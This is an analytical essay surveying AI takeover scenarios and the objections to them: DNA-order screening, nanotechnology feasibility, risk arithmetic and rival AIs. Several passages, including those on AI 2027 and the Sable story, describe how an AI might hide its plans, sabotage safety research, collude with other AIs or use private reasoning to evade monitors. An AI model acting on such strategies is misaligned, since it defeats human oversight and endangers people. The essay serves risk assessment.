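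A commercial laboratory also keeps records of its customers' orders, and its staff can ask what the orders are for. An AI that used such a laboratory would avoid the risk of a careless or talkative helper, but would leave a detailed account of its project with a company that could stop work at any time. Governments have started to treat these laboratories as strategically important. The US Treasury proposed in October 2026 to restrict American investment in certain foreign biotechnology, and National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* lists automated and cloud laboratories among the technologies covered. The proposal would not stop anybody from booking an experiment.

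The human helper in step 3 might also find the work harder than Yudkowsky and Bostrom implied. AI models now do better than virologists with doctorates on written questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists, and top tech leaders want Congress*. The results were less impressive in a 2025 study by the research organization Active Site, which tested whether language models helped novices with laboratory work. The models often gave participants incorrect advice, according to a later analysis of the transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, which Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarizes. Researchers often blame such failures on a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practice and can't easily put into words, but the analysis suggests that wrong instructions contributed too. Models better than those of 2025 will presumably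 make fewer mistakes, but they will still depend on what a beginner notices and reports.

### Checks on DNA orders

The second step looks the simplest, and falling prices have made it easier. Custom genes cost roughly a dollar per DNA letter in 2008 and can now cost less than ten cents. But companies are now more likely to check the orders they receive.

Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (2026), describes screening from the point of view of someone who runs a DNA company. The company compares each order with sequences associated with pathogens, toxins and other biological dangers. If something matches, it investigates the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many companies follow the protocol of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Membership is voluntary, and screening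 costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can win business from competitors that screen.

No American guidance on screening DNA orders existed when Yudkowsky's chapter appeared. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government first published voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. An executive order then made screening a condition of federal research funding, but another order in 2025 withdrew that requirement and left the future of screening uncertain.

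The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules also apply to benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines must not run any job that verified software has not approved, except for limited offline use under approved conditions. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

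The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover laboratories that use only private money. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier, and bills in both chambers would do so. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked for compulsory screening in an open letter in June 2026. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports the reactions of biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but wasn't sure NIST would have enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) was more hopeful about the policy's influence abroad, because foreign companies that want American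 customers may have to meet American standards.

Screening software also has to keep up with protein design. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that some programs failed to flag proteins of concern that had been redesigned with AI tools. The team worked entirely on computers. They told the software's developers and DNA companies privately, helped to write a patch, and published only after it was in use, keeping the sensitive details in a restricted archive. The improved programs caught about 97 percent of the redesigned sequences that the team judged most likely to work. The study is a good example of defenders finding a weakness first, but the programs still missed about 3 percent of those sequences, which is a reason to keep improving them.

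It is hard to predict how these checks would affect Yudkowsky's plan, because they look for known biological dangers and nobody knows what the parts of a protein assembler would look like. The questions about the customer are probably the greater obstacle, for the same reason that identity checks troubled the agent in the Stockholm café. An AI may well succeed with a single order, but if it had to order hundreds of unusual sequences over several months, suppliers would have many more chances to ask what they were for.

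### Building with diamond

Yudkowsky has at times called the end product of step 5 "diamondoid bacteria", meaning microscopic machines that copy themselves, run on sunlight and are made of a material like diamond. titotal, who simulates materials at this scale professionally, reviewed the research and found that the phrase seemed to originate with Yudkowsky in 2021. Researchers had tried building with diamond, but the work had gone badly.

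The main attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started in the early 2000s. They hoped to build a factory, perhaps small enough for a desk, that would turn simple fuels such as natural gas into large objects with every atom in its intended place. They planned to place a few atoms first, then build complex structures, then run many such operations at once, and finally build the factory itself. According to titotal, they expected to complete the first three steps by 2023 and to sell factories by 2030.

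Nearly all the work was theoretical. In one paper, the researchers simulated a tool that places two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale the tool has to bond to the atoms it carries, which titotal compared to gluing a hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then tearing the hand away. In the simulations, the better of two designs left the atoms behind only once in five attempts. If two tools touched, they were likely to fuse. A later paper claimed that a more detailed simulation worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

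Only one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. It gave up on diamond after ten months. The researchers could not image the surface clearly enough to see whether they had moved an atom, so the calculations about the best tool were of no practical use. They then turned to silicon and managed to flip atoms back and forth. titotal found hardly any research on the diamond method from after 2013, although a reader knew of two or three private companies still pursuing it.

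titotal guessed that molecular nanotechnology would take at least 60 more years at the current pace, if it is possible at all. AI might speed up the calculations and some of the experiments, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and repair equipment. A protein machine would not obviously help either, since it would face the same problem of tools that stick together, with less steady hands than a computer-controlled instrument.

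One reader objected that this left out the case Yudkowsky had in mind. titotal had considered only roughly the next decade and assumed no intelligence explosion, so the analysis mainly concerned what human researchers could do with modest help. titotal replied that the physical difficulties still matter when judging whether a superintelligence could overcome them. It would be unfair to treat the 60-year estimate as a forecast for a superintelligence, but anyone proposing a plan that takes a week should give a reason to think those difficulties would disappear.

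Yudkowsky defended the general idea but said he now preferred to talk about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knows how to assemble diamond atom by atom. Covalent bonds are the strong links that form when atoms share electrons. He argued that much weaker forces, which he compared to static cling, hold proteins in their folded shapes, so a machine with strong bonds throughout could be far tougher than a living cell. He thought evolution had not produced such machines because it can't easily reach designs that need many new parts at once.

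titotal answered that covalent bonds already link the amino acids in every protein, and sometimes pin the folds together as well. Weak bonds also have advantages. An enzyme can grip a molecule lightly, change it and let it go, which is just what the diamond tool could not do. The blog post *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* added that "strength" has several meanings, and that a large diamond withstands a sudden blow less well than some materials made of protein.

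Yudkowsky's claim about folded shapes is partly right, because heat can unfold a protein without breaking its chain. His argument gives a reason to think tougher microscopic machines could exist, but not a way to build them from proteins, which step 5 requires.

Readers of titotal's post also disagreed about how much a failed example should matter. One imagined a woman who keeps warning that a ship's boilers will explode and, when an engineer shows that they are sound, says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She may be right, this reader argued, but her listeners should trust the warning a little less. Another replied that the real warning was about a saboteur on board, who might attack the boilers or something else. Both have a point. Doubts about diamond barely affect the case for hacking or hired labour, but molecular nanotechnology is especially important in these scenarios because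 it lets the AI stop needing people.

Chemists have made some progress towards programmable assembly by other means. In 2017 David Leigh's team at the University of Manchester reported a molecular machine that could make any of four versions of a small molecule. The researchers chose the version by changing the order in which they added chemicals to the solution. The machine could not make any of its own parts.

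## Joining the steps into one secret, unopposed plan

To carry out the mail-order DNA plan, or a plan that relies on money, hacking or hired people, an AI would have to complete every step in order before anybody stopped it. The early writers therefore had to make assumptions about the whole plan as well as each step. In most of their stories, one AI quickly gets far ahead of all others and hides what it is doing, and people notice too late.

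### Chains of steps and choices of route

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes two kinds of risk model. In a conjunctive model, a disaster happens only if several conditions all hold, so it cannot be more likely than the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition.

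A takeover plan works only if every step works. Five steps with a 90 percent chance each give the whole plan a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵), and five with an even chance give it about 3 percent (0.5⁵, or 1 in 32). But an AI could choose among many plans, and only one has to work. If ten independent plans each have a 1 in 32 chance, the chance that at least one works is about 27 percent (1 − (31/32)¹⁰). A critic can therefore be right that each scenario is improbable even if the overall risk is high enough to justify worry.

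Real routes all require the AI to stay hidden, and how much this shared requirement matters depends on how hard hiding is. Suppose the AI has a 1 in 2 chance of staying hidden, and the rest of each route has a 1 in 16 chance of working. Each route then has a 1 in 32 chance, and at least one of the ten works about 24 percent of the time. Now suppose the AI has a 1 in 16 chance of staying hidden, and the rest of each route has a 1 in 2 chance. Each route still has a 1 in 32 chance, but the chance that at least one works falls to about 6 percent, because extra routes don't help an AI that people have already found.

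An AI could also retry a failed step, which simply multiplying the steps' probabilities doesn't account for. Suppose it repeats each step until it succeeds or a failure exposes it. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a failed attempt exposes the AI with probability *d*, it completes the step with probability *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). The table shows the results for five steps, each with a 50% chance of success per attempt.

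| Chance that a failed attempt exposes the AI | Chance of completing all five steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 100% | 3% |

The same five steps can be almost hopeless or certain to work, depending on the consequences of a mistake. An AI could post hundreds of job advertisements, because one that nobody answers exposes very little, but after a failed attempt to blackmail a government it probably could not try again. The top row also applies only if the AI has unlimited time, which it would not have if it had rivals.

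### Sotala's case for many routes

In the 2018 book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the researcher Kaj Sotala argued that AI could cause a catastrophe in many different ways. In a blog post summarizing the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, he wrote that most discussion followed one story, in which a research group's AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He agreed with critics that this story had too many specific details, and he worried that people who focused on it would overlook the alternatives.

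Sotala then removed the story's assumptions one at a time. The AI does not have to be superintelligent if it has a few "crucial capabilities", such as skill at manipulating people, cyberwarfare or biological warfare. The better the world's defences are, the more skill it needs. It does not have to escape either. Its owners might release it to make money or keep up with competitors, because they believed it was safe, or because they were dying and desperate for help. An AI that officially only advised a company might in practice run it, if its advice had never been wrong and no manager wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

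An AI might also do terrible harm without dominating the world. Sotala called enough power to threaten a global catastrophe a "major strategic advantage", and he defined such a catastrophe as one that kills at least ten million people. His earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), pointed out that the routes can combine, since an AI that gradually gained a lot of power might later find a way to gain far more.

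Sotala's list of routes is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a flaw in the DNA plan removes the danger. It is less useful for estimating how likely a takeover is. Some of the routes end in a disaster that people survive and contain, so the probabilities of all the routes shouldn't be added together. And a long list is worrying only if at least some of the routes have a reasonable chance of working.

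### What a plan invented by a human can prove

Bostrom's lower-bound argument is a reason to think some of them do. A human invented the DNA plan, and a superintelligence would probably find a better one. If the human's plan would succeed with probability *v*, an AI that could carry it out and chose the best plan available would succeed with probability at least *v*.

The inequality is correct, but it isn't useful until somebody knows *v*. If nobody can build the protein machine in step 4, then *v* is zero, and the inequality means only that the AI's chance is at least zero. Inventing a plan is also much easier than carrying it out. Yudkowsky could write "crack the protein folding problem" as a first step without being able to do it himself.

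Plans that people have carried out give firmer evidence of the minimum an AI could do. Hackers have stolen more than a billion dollars in one attack, and the Wagner Group recruited an arsonist through a messaging app. A system as able as those people could presumably do the same in similar circumstances. But there is no such evidence for the whole plan, because nobody has taken over the world working only through a computer.

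An analogy with chess offers another defence of the scenarios. AI 2027, the 2025 scenario that Kokotajlo and Alexander discussed with Patel, compares guessing the strategy of a superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. A spectator can be confident that the better player will win without knowing how, provided both sides start with the same pieces. A grandmaster with only a king cannot win, even against a beginner. A bodiless AI starts with no hands and runs on computers that belong to its opponents, but they may trust it, and it can take many steps before they know it is working against them. The critics and the early writers disagree mostly about how good this starting position is.

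### The conditions Bostrom stated

Bostrom was fairly careful to state his starting assumptions. He asked how a superintelligence could seize power in a world where "it has as yet no peers". He concluded that it would probably rearrange the Earth's resources to suit its goals, again assuming that it had no intellectual peers, and also that people had not put effective safety measures in place in advance. He also wrote that an agent's power over the future depends on how its abilities compare with those of agents with different goals.

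The shorter texts mostly leave these conditions out. None of the five DNA steps deals with a rival AI or a government that has one. Alexander's virus infects every computer without meeting another AI repairing them. In *That Alien Message*, humanity follows one plan for millions of years, and no second simulated civilization warns the senders. These omissions make the stories easier to follow, but someone who had read only the short versions might conclude that any sufficiently clever AI could take over, whatever else existed at the time.

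Bostrom expected the first AI to have no peers mainly because its takeoff could be fast. He looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb and the satellite, and found that the second country followed the first by between one month and five years. If a takeoff lasts only days or weeks, a project with a one-month lead can finish its takeoff before the next project starts one.

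A lead can also become more valuable during a slower takeoff. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover point, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. It then reaches superintelligence in three more months. If a rival starts six months later, the leader finishes in month 12, when the rival is still three months from the crossover point. The leader then has the only superintelligence for six months, which Bostrom thought would be enough to disable the competition.

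This assumes that nobody interferes during the first twelve months. Bostrom expected that governments which foresaw superintelligence would take over the projects on their own territory, and perhaps steal from, threaten or attack those abroad. But he could not rule out that they would miss it entirely. In 2014, intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard. He thought AI research might need only a personal computer, and a secret project could pass as ordinary software development. This is less plausible now, because the leading projects need enormous data centres whose existence is widely known. Governments are unlikely to overlook such a project, but they could still misjudge what its AI can do.

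Bostrom also argued that an AI could keep a secret better than people can. Human conspirators have to fear each other as well as the police. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the rest, 35 of the 60 could then turn on the other 25, and anyone who foresees this has a reason to back out or talk. An AI that is a single agent has no such factions, and no unhappy employees for a competitor to bribe. This is a real advantage, but it does not extend to the people the AI hires, and it depends on all the copies of the AI wanting the same thing.

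### UberTool and the rest of the economy

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length on Overcoming Bias about whether one AI could pull ahead of everyone else. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is a nickname for very rapid self-improvement by an AI.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks a venture capitalist for money. The company has found a set of tools that can be used to improve each other. It plans to keep improving them in private until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

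Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to such a plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, then using those to build still better ones. In 1968 his team showed an audience of computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this large head start, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up among a large community of makers and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to outpace that community when Engelbart's team could not.

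Yudkowsky replied that the important difference was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought this largely explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's mouse makes a programmer somewhat faster but doesn't change the programmer's brain, whereas an AI that rewrites itself improves the designer of the next version. He added that an AI could seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

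Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about many of the factors that would decide whether a winner pulled far ahead. Hanson listed some that help a winner, such as earlier wins that make later ones easier, and designs in which a few choices matter a great deal. He also listed some that hold a winner back, including leaks of information, shared standards and firms' need for each other's products. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it, but he put most of the weight on self-improvement, while Hanson put it on leaks. Hanson thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than some earlier changes mainly because information had become harder to contain.

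By a rough calculation, Bostrom's specialized AI, which earns several billion dollars a year, would have to double its income about 13 times to match the world economy (2¹³ = 8,192). At one doubling a year, this takes 13 years, during which competitors can copy whatever is working and governments can pass laws. At one doubling a month, it takes just over a year. Yudkowsky's case depends on growth at something like the monthly rate, in a project that others can't copy.

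*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, collects further doubts. It reports Hanson's later comment that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice among reasonable overall designs make a huge difference. It also cites the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, who argues that to become a world power by improving itself, an AI would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people with all their machines and natural resources. He argues that it would do much better to specialize and sell its services, as ambitious people do.

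Hall's argument is convincing but not very reassuring, according to the essay. One good way for an AI to spread would be to become a useful product that many people want to install. Once it was everywhere, even an AI of about human ability might be able to take control of important infrastructure. The AI would then gain power through trade, without first having to outgrow the whole economy.

Events since 2008 have supported each side on a different point. In the interview with Patel, Kokotajlo recalled that Hanson had bet that AI would earn less than a billion dollars in revenue by about 2025, and Patel agreed that Hanson had been too pessimistic. But Hanson has so far been right about leaks, since no company has kept its methods secret long enough to leave the others behind.

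### Rivals, monitors and defenders in 2026

In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models of broadly similar strength. Open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, well within the range of gaps Bostrom found for older technologies. In a fast takeoff, a lead of a few months would be more than enough for the leader to pull away. So far, though, AI has improved over years and several companies have advanced together, as Bostrom expected in a slow takeoff. That balance could still disappear if automated research made progress much faster.

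Secret plans are harder to carry out when defenders have AI models similar to the attacker's. An AI that wanted to break into a bank would have to find a flaw that the bank's own AI tools had missed. Companies and testers also record what agents do and use software to flag anything suspicious. These checks are slower than they should be. The UK's AI Security Institute took up to three days to notice its agents' attacks in July 2026, which is as long as the whole takeover lasts in *That Alien Message*. A more capable system with a plan might have done real harm in that time.

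Yudkowsky warns in *AGI Ruin*, an essay listing reasons to expect disaster, that nothing guarantees events will unfold slowly enough for people to react. He is right, and a few incidents that people caught in time are not much evidence about a far more capable AI. But those incidents do show that the early scenarios were wrong to assume that defenders would do nothing.

Rivals also change when it makes sense for an AI to act. Bostrom's AI waits until it is sure to win, but Sotala pointed out that an AI with competitors may not be able to wait that long. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of succeeding today and would have a 50 percent chance after a year of preparation, but a rival has a 90 percent chance of moving first. Waiting leaves it with a 5 percent chance (0.5 × 0.1), so it does better to act now. In one of Sotala's examples, several AIs reason this way, and their failed attempts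 do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Competition may therefore make a perfectly hidden takeover less likely and a clumsy, early attempt more likely. Such an attempt would at least warn people, though it might also do terrible harm.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

Later writers changed the story to rely on fewer of the disputed assumptions. In his 2022 Cold Takes essay, Holden Karnofsky assumed only that companies build AIs that can do whatever a person can do from a computer, and that for some reason these AIs work together against humanity. His scenario required neither nanotechnology nor superintelligence.

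Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, and the argument depends on this difference. Using another researcher's estimates, Karnofsky calculated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces. The copies could then earn money to buy more computers.

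The AIs would still have to stop people from switching them off. Karnofsky suggested they could do this by setting up an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and factories. Human allies might rent it in their own names, or the AIs might secretly use a company's servers while appearing to do their ordinary work. The plan still needs accomplices and some secrecy, but it doesn't need a laboratory breakthrough.

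Karnofsky also considered the objection that many companies and governments would have AIs, and that these would keep each other in check. He replied that this would not help if the AIs all preferred to side with one another. He expected some warning signs, but compared the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

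One reply, *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, objected that Karnofsky had assumed that all the AIs would coordinate smoothly. This assumption is the weakest part of his argument. Shared code does not guarantee shared aims, since two copies of a chess program playing each other will each try to win. AIs from different companies would have to find each other, agree on terms and trust each other to keep them, while any of them could gain its owner's favour by reporting the rest. Coordination would be much easier for copies of one model with the same goals, so Karnofsky's argument is more convincing for a single company's AI than for all the world's AIs.

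Karnofsky's numbers no longer look eccentric. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes the kind of powerful AI his company is trying to build. It could run in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It would have no body, but could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He acknowledges that the response time of the physical world might limit such systems.

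### Factories handed over in public

In AI 2027, the AI gets its factories because governments want it to have them. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, develops a model called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4's goals differ from the company's, and it sabotages research that might reveal this.

An older model then finds that Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to do the work badly. Somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, causing a public outcry. Exposure like this would probably have ended the plan in the early scenarios, but here the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to keep using the model.

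Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 advises politicians and generals, who find it extremely useful. During 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where AIs direct factory construction, and by the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. That would be more than 20 times the recent worldwide rate of industrial robot installation, which is about half a million a year. The American and Chinese AIs, which have different goals, make a deal at humanity's expense and present it as a peace treaty. Their joint successor kills nearly everyone in 2030, when it has enough robots to do without people.

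The scenario handles several of the old objections well. The AI has a near rival, which gives people a reason not to switch it off. Construction workers take well-paid jobs in the zones and openly follow its instructions, so it doesn't need a gullible stranger. It doesn't use irresistible persuasion either. AI 2027 says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

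Its weak points are speed and the behaviour of governments. Only nine months pass between an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and one that outperforms people at everything. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander described the sceptics' view that a shortage of computing power could slow AI research, while regulations and factory construction times could slow everything else. He answered the first point by arguing that cleverer researchers get more out of the same computers, and attributed about half of AI's growth since 2020 to better methods. That helps to explain a fast rise in intelligence, but not how factories could be built so quickly. The factories in the story depend on two governments waiving their rules and on investors supplying trillions of dollars almost at once.

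The outcome also depends on a close vote. In the other ending of AI 2027, the company goes back to a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. Outside researchers help make its successors safe, and a small committee ends up with enormous power over the world. AI 2027 recommends neither course.

Some writers think AI could gain power openly, without any plot. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by 80,000 Hours, argues that AI systems would have a better chance of disempowering people if they already held crucial roles in the economy. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* adds that ordinary people have influence partly because states and companies need their labour and can't ignore the possibility that they will stop working. People would lose that influence once machines did the work. This scenario doesn't require secrecy, a single leading AI or a sudden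 takeoff, but it does require people to keep giving up control for many years, despite having many chances to change their minds. Agar's claim that people would solve the problem in time is harder to apply here, because at each stage they might not see a problem.

### The covert route again

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to a secret takeover in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, the story starts in the near future, when a company called Galvanic finishes training a model named Sable. Sable looks into many ways of gaining power. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, it chooses to release a virus that seems mild but later causes hundreds of rare cancers. People then turn to the AI for cures.

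Sable's plan is more modest than the 2008 plan, because Sable keeps people alive and working while it still needs them. Yudkowsky and Soares again warned readers not to treat the details as a prediction. The Spectator's reviewer, in *The end is nigh*, found the book's argument urgent but not well developed. A story can show how the steps might fit together, but it can't supply the missing evidence about any of them.

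Sable's secrecy also depends on its ability to reason in raw numbers instead of words, which current models mostly lack. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the video version changed this detail from the book to bring the story closer to existing systems. Agent-4 in AI 2027 has a similar private language. Today's leading models do much of their reasoning in text, which people and other models can check for signs of a plan. The text does not always faithfully record how a model reached its answer, but an AI would find it much harder to hide a takeover plan if it had to think it through in readable English.

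The table compares the main scenarios by what each one assumes.

| Scenario | AIs involved | Speed | What stays secret | Source of physical power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's DNA plan (2008) | One | About a week once it can design proteins | The purpose of the orders | Molecular nanotechnology |
| *That Alien Message* (2008) | One, represented by a united humanity | Three days | Its intelligence and its plan | Molecular nanotechnology |
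| Bostrom's takeover (2014) | One, with no peers | Fast or medium takeoff | Its abilities and goals, until nobody can stop it | Machines and weapons it designs |
| Alexander's virus (2016) | One, in many copies | Not stated | The virus, until it has spread | Threats that make people hand over resources |
| Tegmark's Prometheus (2017) | One, which its makers control | Months | The AI's role in the business | Companies and staff |
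| Cold Takes (2022) | Hundreds of millions of human-level copies | No sudden jump to superintelligence | Their goals, until they have a safe base | Human allies, robots and factories |
| AI 2027 (2025) | Two leading AIs, which make a deal | Nine months to superintelligence, then about two and a half years | Their goals | Factories that governments want built |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable (2025) | One | Slow enough for people to come to depend on it | Its plan and its part in the pandemic | People who need its cures |
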